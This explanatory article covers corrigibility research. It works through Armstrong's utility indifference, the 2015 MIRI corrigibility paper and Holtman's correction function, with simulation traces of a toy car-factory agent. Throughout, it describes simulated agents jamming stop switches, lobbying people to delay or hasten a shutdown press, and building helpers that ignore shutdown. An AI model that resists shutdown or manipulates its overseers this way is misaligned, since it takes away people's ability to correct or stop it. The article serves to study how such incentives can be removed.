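# Correction functions and proofs of corrigibility in simulated agents

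## Why an agent resists correction, and what the 2015 paper left open

In AI safety research, an agent is corrigible if it does not resist authorized attempts to change its goals or switch it off. One proposed way to make an agent corrigible is a correction function, an extra reward that the agent collects once, when someone presses its stop button. The reward is sized so that the agent neither loses nor gains from the press. Koen Holtman, a researcher in Eindhoven, published a design of this kind in 2019, with a mathematical proof and a simulator in which a small artificial agent runs a car factory. Holtman (2020) explains in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that the design builds on work from 2015, in which researchers posed the problem but could not solve it.

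### Rewards, values and a parcel robot

The problem arises for agents that maximize utility, and the usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state. The agent picks an action, and the state and the action together determine how probable each possible next state is. A reward function R gives a number to every step from one state to the next. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor gamma, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent's utility is the sum of all its discounted rewards, and the value V of a state is the utility that an agent can expect if it starts there and always acts for the best. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, sets the model up in these terms. The value function obeys a simple recursion:

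V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, s′) + gamma × V(s′) )

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step in which it sorts parcels and 0 for any other step, including those it spends switched off. With a discount factor gamma of 0.9, sorting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and being switched off is worth 0. Now suppose people will switch the robot off after the current step unless it spends that step permanently jamming the switch. If it sorts, it gets 1 in total. If it jams the switch, it gets 0 now but can sort forever from the next step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A utility maximizer therefore jams the switch, even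 though its reward includes no term for staying switched on.

The general form of this argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless their builders counteracted them, including a tendency to protect the utility function from modification. His usual example is a chess robot, which would resist having checkers added to its goal because it would then play less chess (Omohundro 2013, *Rational agents have universal drives*).

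When the robot compares a future in which it has the new goal with one in which it keeps the old goal, it scores both by the goal it has now, so the future with the new goal nearly always scores lower. This is true even if the robot knows that its makers intended the new goal all along, because its current reward function gives no points for that fact.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, listed three exceptions: a peculiar utility function that refers to its own stored copy, a utility function so large that deleting unused parts of it saves worthwhile storage, and a conflict in which an agent gains by visibly adding a desire for retaliation to its own goals. He thought the first two unlikely in practice. The argument also applies only to agents that behave like expected-utility maximizers and can foresee the change. Omohundro defended the first condition with an argument from economics.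 An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and he expected competition and self-improvement to remove such flaws. Real systems may never become that consistent, but the formal work that followed assumes a utility maximizer.

### Why a switch is not enough

The incentive to resist correction does not matter for most machines. Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car whose builders include an emergency off switch and make sure that nothing the car controls can damage the switch or keep people away from it. The car's software might score higher with the switch broken, but it cannot break it.

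That solution depends on a fixed list of actuators, the parts through which a machine acts on the world. An agent that can build new actuators or gain control of existing ones has no such list, and Holtman says any sufficiently advanced agent with an Internet connection can do this. It could write software that runs elsewhere, or send messages to the people who guard the switch. A designer would have to foresee and block every route, including routes that do not exist when the agent starts. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) made the related point that an AI with an off button would probably discover the button and secure control of it before doing anything suspicious, though he granted that the button would still make the setup somewhat safer.

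Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* against relying on a large reward penalty whenever the agent deceives its programmers or blocks the button. The penalty leaves the incentive to keep the goal in place, so the agent has reason to search for ways of influencing the programmers that fall outside the written definition of deception. They argued that it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if it finds nothing. They wanted an agent in which the incentive never arises.

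### Five requirements for an agent with a stop button

Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It introduced the term "corrigible" to the field and narrowed the general problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The four researchers did not expect anyone to use these methods to install shutdown buttons in real agents. They chose shutdown, the crudest form of correction, because they wanted a case simple enough to analyze mathematically.

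The agent has two goals. A normal utility function applies as long as nobody has pressed the button, and a second one, which rewards shutting down, applies afterwards. Holtman, whose agents score one step at a time, turns these into two reward functions, R_N and R_S. The task is to combine the two into a single function that meets five requirements, or desiderata:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
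2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. The agent has an incentive to build helpers and successors only insofar as these obey the shutdown command too.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal goal.

Holtman later added a sixth. The second and third are in tension, as the parcel robot shows when its designers give it a one-time reward for someone pressing the button. If the reward is 5, sorting and accepting the press brings 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is still less than the 9 for jamming. If the reward is 20, the robot does best to press the button itself, because it loses one step of sorting but gets 0.9 × 20 = 18, against 10 for a lifetime of parcels. Soares and colleagues proved for their own model that the agent will accept a loss to avoid the press if the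 payoff for shutdown is too low, and to cause the press if the payoff is too high. The second failure worried them more than may seem warranted, because even an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

### Indifference

An intermediate reward for being shut down removes both the incentive to jam the button and the incentive to press it. For the robot, that reward is 10, the value of the running state. Sorting parcels and accepting the press is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while jamming the button or pressing the button itself is worth 9, so the robot sorts parcels. This approach is called indifference, because the agent neither loses nor gains when people stop it. A slightly different amount would also work if jamming meant giving up a lot of reward, but the less the agent gives up by manipulating the button, the closer the amount must be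 to the exact value.

A compensating reward that the designers fix in advance will not stay exact for long. Suppose the warehouse's traffic doubles and the robot now earns 2 per step. Running is then worth 20, the promised 10 is too small, and jamming (0.9 × 20 = 18) is again worth more than sorting (2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11). Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery. People can't solve this by choosing the amount when they press the button, because the agent can then try to influence their choice.

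Armstrong's solution was to have the agent calculate the correction itself when its goal changes. He had proposed indifference in a 2010 technical report, and his 2015 paper extended it from switching an agent off to any change of its goal. When the signal for a new goal arrives, the agent's score rises by the amount it could still have expected under the old goal and falls by the amount it can expect under the new one. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) defines the compensation as the difference between these two expected values. Holtman calls the step a major insight and builds on it.

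Armstrong rejected making the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button, because the concept is hard to define in basic terms and he did not want to plant a false belief in a system that might become very intelligent. Indifference changes the agent's values and leaves its beliefs alone. The agent still behaves much as it would if it held the false belief, and this causes problems.

### What stayed open

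Soares and colleagues tested a variation of Armstrong's method in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The method partly works. The agent shuts down after a press. Before a press, it would not give up anything, however small, merely to make one more or less likely, and it behaves exactly like an agent with the normal goal that is certain nobody will press the button.

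An agent has no reason to make its shutdown machinery work if it is certain that a correction will make up for any value it loses when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machines on a building site. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but it won't if that takes any extra effort. Suppose software that ignores the button gives the agent a value of 10 under its normal goal, while software that obeys the button takes slightly more work to write and gives it 9.99. Suppose too that machines that keep running after a press give it a value of −1,000 under the shutdown goal. With the disobedient software, the correction after a press is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which brings the total back to 10. With the obedient software the total is 9.99, so the agent prefers the disobedient software by 0.01. The margin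 would be the same if the loss were a million, because the correction that makes the agent indifferent to the press also makes up for the loss from any damage it has arranged to happen afterward.

This fails the fourth requirement outright, and the authors thought it the harder of two problems to fix because the technique depends on the compensation. It also exposes a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements. An agent that pursues every small gain on its normal goal devotes no resources to obedient helpers, so somebody has to decide how much it should devote. The amount can't be unlimited, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

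The second problem concerns gambles. An agent will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It can also build a small arm that presses its own stop button on tails. A press gives the agent the amount it expects to earn if nobody presses. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so that amount is 10. The plan is therefore worth 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues called this managing the news. An agent that could not reach its button might instead commit to acting destructively after every disappointment so that people press it. The researchers thought that treating hypothetical cases differently might fix the problem, but left the details to later work.

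A third, separate problem is that somebody must first define shutting down. For an agent halfway through a construction job, it could mean dropping the controls of its cranes at once or staying active for days to take the building apart. Soares and colleagues assumed that a good definition existed, and said that the assumption was unrealistic. They called the field "wide open" and said that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization altogether.

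The two 2015 papers differ somewhat on the worst failure, in which an agent neglects its shutdown behavior. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, though it still leads the agent to take bad gambles. Armstrong was less confident. He wrote that his agent might dismantle the button for raw materials, and he conceded in a footnote that it might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might create helpers that lack it. He hoped a small tweak would be enough.

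### From 2015 to 2020

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the corrigibility paper as a report in October 2014, and its authors presented it at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in Austin in January 2015. Holtman submitted the first version of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) on 5 August 2019. The second version, of 3 April 2020, keeps the same underlying mathematics but replaces notation based on the 2015 paper with the more familiar notation of Markov decision processes. It also improves the simulator, where rounding errors had made the button press come one step late in a few runs.

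The next paper, Holtman's *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), replaced the stop button with an input terminal, through which people can send the agent a new reward function as often as they like. A short version appeared in the proceedings of AGI-20, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at solving problems in general. A longer version followed as a preprint in July 2020, with the full proofs and a design for an agent that learns.

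In the abstract of his 2019 paper, Holtman describes a safety layer that he says makes utility-maximizing agents corrigible however advanced they are, including possible future AGI, by counteracting their incentive to resist changes to their goals. He claims to prove that the layer works as intended in a large set of "non-hostile universes". He also claims, contrary to the 2015 result, that the corrected agents have an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer. He adds that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features, and that how an agent should degrade after a successful attack remains partly an open problem.

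## The simulated car factory and the model of the agent

Holtman developed his safety layer on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. In every time step, the agent has the resources to build ten cars, either petrol or electric. Before anyone presses the stop button, the normal reward function R_N gives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the press, R_S gives −2 for each petrol car and still gives 1 for each electric car. The button therefore stops petrol production and leaves the factory running. In the 2020 version, the people decide at some point that they now like electric cars much better.

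If the agent leaves them alone, the people press the button just after its sixth action. But the agent can also lobby them. A lobbying step yields nine petrol cars instead of ten and moves the press later or earlier, as the agent chooses. A parameter called lpower sets how far. With an lpower of 2, one lobbying action shifts the press by two steps. Holtman writes each run down as an action trace, in which five symbols stand for everything that happens:

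| Symbol | Event |
|---|---|
| `p` | The agent builds 10 petrol cars |
| `e` | The agent builds 10 electric cars |
| `>` | The agent builds 9 petrol cars and lobbies for a later press |
| `<` | The agent builds 9 petrol cars and lobbies for an earlier press |
| `#` | The people press the button |

Holtman later explained that the two lobbying symbols are arrows, one pushing the `#` to a later time and the other pulling it to an earlier one. He thought his 2020 paper made the setup clearer because it treats the factory as a game between two players, the agent and the people.

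### What the baseline agent does

The baseline agent has no correction at all. It knows when the people will press the button and how much a lobbying action will move them, and its discount factor gamma is 0.9. Holtman ran it for a factory lifetime of 25 steps at sixteen values of lpower, of which these are nine:

| lpower | Action trace | Lobbying steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | 0 |
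| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | 1 |
| 0.3 | `ppp>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | 4 |
| 0.5 | `>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeeeee` | 11 |
| 0.6 | `p>>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeee` | 12 |
| 0.8 | `p>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` | 23 |
| 1.0 | `ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` | 19 |
| 2.0 | `ppppp>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p` | 10 |
| 5.0 | `ppppp>pppp>pppp>pppp>pppp` | 4 |

With no lobbying power, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the other 19. At every other setting, it lobbies to delay the button press.

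A step of petrol production earns 20 and a step of electric production earns 10, so the agent gains 10 for each step the button press is delayed. A lobbying step earns 18, which is 2 less than petrol production. With an lpower of 0.2, the agent lobbies once, in step 6, and the press comes after step 7. It gives up 2 to gain 10 one step later, which is worth 9 after discounting. It waits until step 6 because later losses are discounted more.

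The traces fit the rule that the press comes 6 steps into the run, plus lpower steps for each lobbying action, rounded up to a whole step. At an lpower of 0.2, one lobbying action delays the press by a step, and a second step of delay would take six actions in all, because five shift the press by exactly one step. Discounted back to the start of the run, the agent would lose about 7.3 from the five extra actions and gain only 4.8 from the extra step of petrol cars, so it does not lobby more. At 0.3, the second step of delay takes only three extra actions. The agent loses 3.8 from these, so it lobbies for the second step. It does not lobby for a third because it would lose 4.4 and gain 4.3.

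The amount of lobbying is a poor guide to how strongly the agent resists. At 0.8 it lobbies in 23 of its 25 steps, and the people press the button only when the factory's lifetime is over. At 5.0 it lobbies only four times, yet the people never press the button. The agent loses four of 250 cars, so production would look almost normal to an observer.

### A balance set by hand

The agent lobbies because the press halves its earnings, so one remedy is to raise the reward for electric cars after the press. Holtman fixed lpower at 0.6 and varied this reward. At a reward of 2 the lobbying disappeared. Ten electric cars then earn 20, as much as ten petrol cars did before the press, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on influencing the timing of the press. The higher reward doesn't change the agent's behavior after the press, since each petrol car still loses it 2.

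The designers would have to set this number before starting the agent, and like the fixed payment to the parcel robot, it can go out of date. If the agent improved its assembly line and made 20 petrol cars per step, a reward of 2 per electric car would be half the amount needed, and the agent would lobby again.

If people chose the reward per electric car only when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that choice too. Once it had persuaded them to set the reward at 3, it would earn 30 in every step after the press, so it would gain from an early press as well as a high reward.

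Holtman therefore follows Armstrong and has the agent calculate the balancing amount itself. To do that, the agent has to assign a value to a future in which it pursues a different goal, and Holtman built a model of the agent that includes such futures.

### A reward function inside the world

In the usual model, the agent's actions can change everything in the world but not the reward function, which is outside it. Holtman calls such an agent Platonic. Even if it knows the physics of its universe perfectly, it uses no resources to protect its reward function, because nothing can change that function.

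Holtman instead splits the world state into two parts, written r x, where r is the agent's current reward function and x is everything else, including a full record of the past. The next state is s y, where s is the same function as r unless someone has reprogrammed the agent or it has reprogrammed itself. Because the agent predicts the whole state, it also predicts changes to its own reward function.

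The function p(r x, a, s y) gives the probability that action a, taken in state r x, leads to state s y. Apart from the agent's choice of action, it covers every process in the universe, including people and their institutions, the weather, falling apples, and any machines the agent has built. The model makes no basic distinction between moving a robot arm with digital commands and influencing a person with messages, so lobbying is another way to change the next state, and no rule in the model forbids it.

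Holtman treats new equipment similarly. His set of actions contains every sequence of commands the agent could send to any actuator that might exist. Commands to an actuator that doesn't exist yet have no effect. An agent that builds new actuators therefore needs no new model, and a safety argument in this model does not depend on a fixed list of things the agent can control.

Holtman classified his agent using the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic types that Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguished in 2016. His agent is realistic because it foresees the consequences of changes to itself and judges them by its current goal. He thought the Platonic agent was close to the ignorant type, but he gave it a separate name because nothing in its universe can change its utility function.

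Soares and colleagues had used a Platonic agent, and in 2019 Holtman blamed this for part of their negative result. He no longer fully supports that diagnosis and now says they failed because they used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the coin toss from the 2015 paper, the conditional probability gave the agent's plan a value of 10, because the button stayed unpressed only if the coin landed heads. The counterfactual gives 5, because it keeps the button unpressed without changing the coin's chance of landing tails.

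If the later diagnosis is right, a Platonic agent could also have been made indifferent to its button. The realistic model is still needed to study whether an agent will protect its safety layer, because a Platonic agent can't lose its reward function.

### Judging a successor by the current goal

Two equations define the realistic agent. The first is for the action that the agent π* takes when it finds itself in state r x:

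π*(r x) = the action a that maximizes Σ p(r x, a, s y) × ( r(r x, s y) + gamma × V(r, s y) )

The sum runs over all possible next states s y. The agent scores the next step by r, the reward function it finds in its current state, and adds the discounted value of what follows. The second equation defines that value:

V(r_c, r x) = Σ p(r x, π*(r x), s y) × ( r_c(r x, s y) + gamma × V(r_c, s y) )

V now takes two reward functions. The first, r_c, is the present agent's, and it scores the outcomes at every future step. The second, r, is part of the world state and determines what the agent in that state will do. In the usual model, one reward function both determines the actions and scores them, so the value of a state is the most reward the agent could get from it. Here the two functions may differ, so V uses the action the future agent will choose under r and scores it with r_c, instead of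 taking the maximum over all actions.

The factory makes this concrete. Suppose it runs forever, no button exists, and the agent in charge has either R_N or R_S as its whole reward function. An R_N agent builds ten petrol cars per step and an R_S agent builds ten electric ones. With gamma at 0.9, a steady reward per step is worth ten times that amount in total, which gives four values:

| | R_N agent in charge | R_S agent in charge |
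|---|---|---|
| Scored by R_N | 200 | 100 |
| Scored by R_S | −200 | 100 |

An R_N agent that could swap its reward function for R_S would compare the two numbers in the top row and keep R_N. An R_S agent offered the reverse swap would compare those in the bottom row and have an even stronger reason to refuse. Neither comparison includes how the successor would rate its own work. Everitt and colleagues proved that agents of this kind have an incentive to keep their successors' reward functions equivalent to their own, though a large enough reward for giving up the function can outweigh it.

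The model also fixes the discount factor, which is as much a part of the agent's goal as the reward function. The rest of the machinery the agent uses to compute its choices stays outside the simulated world, where nothing can damage it, though Holtman thinks the same design and proofs would work if more of it were moved inside. He also assumes that the sensors are accurate. A real factory agent might raise its score with objects that only look like cars, a problem he considers important but sets aside.

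The agent also lacks a sensible attitude to risk. Holtman points out that it would accept a gamble with a 25.0001% chance of quadrupling car production, even if losing would end production. Most people would refuse. He says that a more cautious agent could also be modeled and proved corrigible.

In a 2021 discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Holtman explained that the model has so many free parameters that it can describe almost any agent in almost any world, provided one can choose the reward function after watching what the agent does. It therefore predicts very little about how a particular AI system will behave. Holtman uses it as an engineering specification, to define exactly what one must add to an agent to make it corrigible.

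### One reward function with two open slots

The agent in the factory has a single reward function R, which contains both R_N and R_S and switches between them according to a button sensor:

- R = R′_N, if nobody has pressed the button
- R = R_S + f, if someone has just pressed it
- R = R_S, if someone pressed it earlier

R′_N is R_N plus a further term g. Both f and g are placeholders for functions that a designer can choose. In the baseline agent both are zero, written f_0 and g_0, so the agent gets no extra reward at the press. The correction function f_c will take the place of f, which adds reward only in the single step after the press.

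The agent has the same reward function R before and after the button is pressed, because the button belongs to x, the part of the world outside r. The press only changes which line of R applies. Holtman can therefore use utility preservation to his advantage, since an agent that protects R from change also protects the rules for what happens after a press, which are part of R. Like the baseline agent, it can still have a reason to influence the timing of the press, and f has to remove that reason.

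### The simulator

The simulator implements the model exactly for universes with finitely many states and a finite lifetime. It finds the best action by exhaustive search, trying every possible action in every possible course of events and adding up the discounted rewards. Holtman published the code under the open-source Apache license.

For the simulations, he changed how the agent handles ties. When several actions are equally good, the agent in the equations picks one, but the simulator finds them all and can print a trace for each, so that a reader can see when the agent is indifferent. If a successor agent would be indifferent between building petrol and electric cars, the simulator assumes it will make the choice that is worse by the current agent's standard.

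Holtman developed the simulator, the model and the proofs at the same time. He chose f_c by simulating candidate functions for the f slot with g set to zero. He also tested correction functions based on the 2015 paper in the simulated factory and saw the failures that Soares and colleagues had predicted. This gave him more confidence in the code and in the factory as a way to detect bad incentives.

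A simulation covers one small world at a time, whereas a proof covers every world that meets its assumptions. Trying to write the proof also led Holtman to a flaw that the simulations had not revealed. He could not complete the proof without assuming that the universe behaves the same whichever reward function the agent has. He then found a way for an agent to benefit if that assumption failed, and reproduced the behavior in the simulator.

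The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but Holtman wrote both, using the same model. He said that an independent reimplementation of the simulator and its scenarios would be valuable.

Holtman's paper describes the simulated agents as superintelligent. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who studies power-seeking in AI, objected in the 2021 discussion that it would be more accurate to say that Holtman computes optimal policies in toy environments and claims that these represent scenarios of interest for AGI. Turner also doubted that the proofs establish as much as the abstract suggests. Holtman replied that he had defined "superintelligent" in a deliberately provocative way to make readers stop and think. In the paper it means "maximally adapted to solving the problem of utility maximization in its universe".

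Turner's description is more informative than Holtman's definition, but the two are compatible. In a universe of 25 steps and a few actions, a short program is as well adapted as any agent could be. The runs therefore provide some evidence about more intelligent agents. If the simulated agent finds no profitable way to lobby, a more intelligent agent in the same factory would find none either, because the search has already tried everything. This reasoning doesn't extend to a richer factory. When Holtman let an agent with f_c build a second assembly line, the agent was indifferent to whether that line could ever be stopped.

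## The correction function, step by step

The correction function f_c, which Holtman put in the slot f of the agent's reward function, is the difference between two values:

f_c(rx) = V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

The state rx is the world at the moment of the button press. To compute f_c, the agent imagines two other agents in its own place. One has R′_N as its entire reward function, so it ignores the button and keeps building petrol cars. V(R′_N, R′_N x) is the value it can expect, scored by R′_N. The other has R_S and builds electric cars, and V(R_S, R_S x) is the value it can expect, scored by R_S. Neither imagined agent has f in its reward function, so the definition isn't circular.

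The correction function adds the value of carrying on under R′_N to compensate the agent for the reward it would have earned if nobody had pressed the button. It subtracts the value of acting under R_S because the agent will earn that value anyway by building electric cars, and would otherwise receive it on top of full compensation. Holtman describes the deduction as stopping the agent from considering, before the press, what it could earn under R_S afterwards.

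### An endless factory

The simulated factory closes after 25 steps, but the numbers are simplest if it runs forever. In that case, continuing to build petrol cars is worth 200 under R_N, and building electric cars is worth 100 under R_S. When g is zero, R′_N equals R_N, so the correction is 200 − 100 = 100.

At the moment of the press, the agent therefore expects

10 + 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 200

The 10 is for the first batch of electric cars, the 100 is the correction, and the last term is the discounted value of all later electric cars. If nobody had pressed the button, the agent would expect 20 + 0.9 × 200, which is also 200. Holtman proves that the two values are equal when the button is pressed in every world that meets his assumptions.

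The correction depends only on the state at the press, so it doesn't change what the agent builds afterwards. If the agent built petrol cars in the first step, it would still collect the correction, but it would lose 20 on the cars and expect −20 + 100 + 90 = 170. It expects 200 from building electric cars, so it builds those.

f_c needs both the compensation and the deduction. With the compensation alone, the press would be worth 10 + 200 + 90 = 300, and the agent would want it as soon as possible. With the deduction alone, the press would be worth 10 − 100 + 90 = 0, and the agent would resist it even more than the baseline agent does.

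Because the agent computes the correction when people press the button, the amount reflects changes in the factory. If the agent improves its assembly line and builds 20 petrol cars per step, carrying on is worth 400. The correction rises to 300, and the press is worth 10 + 300 + 90 = 400. In a factory with a closing date, the correction shrinks over time. With 25 steps in all, it is about 86 if people press the button after step 6, when 19 steps remain, and about 41 if they press it after step 20.

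### Why lobbying stops paying

Suppose that people in the endless factory will press the button after the current step, and that lpower is 1, so one lobbying action can delay the press by one step. The baseline agent, which has no correction, expects 100 from the moment of the press. The corrected agent expects 200. Their options in the current step compare as follows:

| Action | Baseline agent | Corrected agent |
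|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110 | 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press | 18 + 0.9 × 110 = 117 | 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198 |

The baseline agent gives up 2 now, and one step later it is back in the same position, which is worth 110 instead of 100. After discounting, the increase is worth 9, more than the 2 it gave up. Lobbying in every step is even better, with a value of 18 / (1 − 0.9) = 180.

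The corrected agent also gives up 2, but its next state is worth 200 whether or not people have pressed the button. Lobbying for an earlier press fails for the same reason.

The simulations agree with this arithmetic. Holtman ran both agents at five levels of lobbying power, over 25 steps:

| lpower | Baseline agent | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
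| 0.5 | `>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeeeee` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 1.0 | `ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 2.0 | `ppppp>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p>p` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 5.0 | `ppppp>pppp>pppp>pppp>pppp` | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |

The corrected agent never lobbies, and its trace is always the same as that of the baseline agent with no lobbying power. With an lpower of 5, a single lobbying action could delay the press by five steps, but the corrected agent still builds its ten cars.

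The correction takes away the gain from lobbying, and lobbying loses the agent one car, so the agent prefers not to lobby. If lobbying lost no cars, the agent would have no preference either way.

### Why the design pays the agent at all

Designers can also remove an incentive to manipulate an event without giving the agent any compensation. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot that hands out wristbands at the door of a concert to people it takes to be 18 or over. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification. Humans check one person in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if the check shows that it made a mistake at the door.

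The robot gives everyone a wristband. A wristband for someone who looks too young brings in 1 at the bar and carries less than a 1% risk of losing 1.

One of their remedies is to make the reward at the bar depend on whether this person would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot can't influence the answer, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. In the car factory, the corresponding rule would switch the agent to R_S at the time people would have pressed the button if the agent had never lobbied, so lobbying would achieve nothing.

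But the agent would be following a calculation about what people would have done, and would treat a real press only as evidence for that calculation. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method isn't useful when people want to control the agent through the actual event. For such cases they offer another method, which uses events that the agent can't influence or tell apart from the real one. With Holtman's correction, the real press determines which reward function applies, and the correction term removes the agent's reason to interfere with the press.

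### What the agent knows about the press

The corrected agent's calculations include an exact prediction of when people will press the button, so Holtman warns that it is "not completely accurate" to say the agent believes nobody will ever press it. In the endless factory, the corrected agent assigns its next state a value of 200, which is the sum 10 + 100 + 90, and all three terms describe what happens after a press. The prediction usually doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the total is the same as without a press, but Holtman says it does in some corner cases.

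Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "effective disbelief" for an agent that behaves as if an event could never happen, whatever it believes. Suppose an agent gets a fixed reward if a coin lands heads, regardless of its bets. It will bet on tails at any odds, since its bets affect its reward only if the coin lands tails. An agent certain of tails would place the same bets, but this one knows that heads is possible.

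The corrected agent also differs from an agent that believes nobody will press the button. Suppose that it can't lobby and that people will press the button after step 6. In step 3, someone offers it a wager in which it gives up one petrol car now and receives 100 petrol cars in step 10 if nobody has pressed the button by then. An agent that believed nobody would press the button would accept, but the corrected agent declines. When people press the button, its compensation is the value that an R′_N agent could expect from the world at that point, where the button is down and the 100 cars will never arrive.

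More accurately, before the press, the corrected agent acts as if pressing the button would not change its goal. It can still foresee that people will press the button and plan around the other effects of the press. Holtman also uses the phrase "counter-factual assumption that the button will never be pressed", but says that this too fails to cover every corner case.

### Earlier correction terms and the impossible condition

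Armstrong (2010) introduced indifference in *Utility indifference* by imagining a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. He wanted the AI to be indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

The method compares all possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment when the explosives either go off or fail. In the worlds where they go off, it subtracts the average utility of those worlds from the AI's utility and adds the average utility of the worlds where they fail. The two groups then have the same average utility.

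This works only if the explosives might fail. An average over the worlds where they fail is a total divided by a probability. If the AI works out in advance that they can't fail, the total and the probability are both zero, and the average is undefined. Armstrong recommended having something like a quantum measurement decide the outcome, so that the AI could never be sure of it. His 2015 paper built the same safeguard into the signal that changes an agent's goal. The signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, and the agent's compensation is the value it could expect if that happened. Armstrong noted that designers could set the chance to zero, but that this might interfere with the AI's calculations about what would have happened otherwise.

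Soares and colleagues wrote their version of the correction term as follows:

f(a₁) = E[ U_N | not pressed; a₁ ] − E[ U_S | pressed; a₁ ]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action, U_N and U_S are the normal and shutdown utility functions, and E is the expected value over only the cases named after the vertical bar. The authors noted that an agent with many steps would need a separate compensation and deduction for every partial history. Holtman's f_c provides them, because each world state in his model contains a complete record of the past.

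Holtman translated this term into his own model so that he could run it in the factory. He had to make some choices, since the original model has only two actions. He took a₁ to be the last action before the press, rather than everything the agent had done up to then, so the term starts its calculation one step before the press.

In the factory, the agent can predict with certainty that people will press the button in the next step. The compensation is then an average over cases with zero probability, so it is undefined. The simulator needed some value, and Holtman chose zero, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words.

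In the endless factory, the compensation would be 0. The deduction would start one step before the press, so it would include the last ten petrol cars, which R_S scores at −20, and would come to −20 + 0.9 × 100 = 70. The correction would therefore be −70, and the press would be worth 100 − 70 = 30, compared with 100 for the baseline agent. The correction was meant to make the agent indifferent, but it would give the agent a stronger reason to resist.

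In the simulation, the agent with this term lobbied for a later press at all five levels of lobbying power. At an lpower of 0.2 it lobbied repeatedly, while the baseline agent lobbied only once. Holtman says that no other constant would have produced the right balance. The value of carrying on changes with time. In a factory with 25 steps, it is about 173 after step 6 and about 159 after step 10.

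These runs provide little evidence about how the 2015 term performs when the press is uncertain, because the term is well defined in that case. The simulation reveals a separate weakness that matters especially for advanced agents, because the better an agent predicts people, the closer it comes to the case where the term is undefined.

### Paying twice for the last batch of cars

Holtman next removed the conditions and kept the rest. The compensation became the expected value under the normal goal given the last action, and the deduction became the expected value under the shutdown goal given the same action. Both are always defined, and the agent behaved much better, but it still lobbied when its lobbying power was high:

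| lpower | Agent with the term without conditions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 0.5 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 1.0 | `p<<p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 2.0 | `<<#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |
| 5.0 | `<#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` |

This time it lobbied for an earlier press. With an lpower of 5, it brought about its own correction after a single step.

This happens because the calculation still starts one step before the press and so replays the agent's last action. Suppose this action was to lobby for an earlier press, which also produces nine petrol cars. R_N scores these cars at 18 and R_S scores them at −18. At the press, the agent receives the difference, 36, on top of the correction it should get, even though it has already earned 18 for these cars in the ordinary way.

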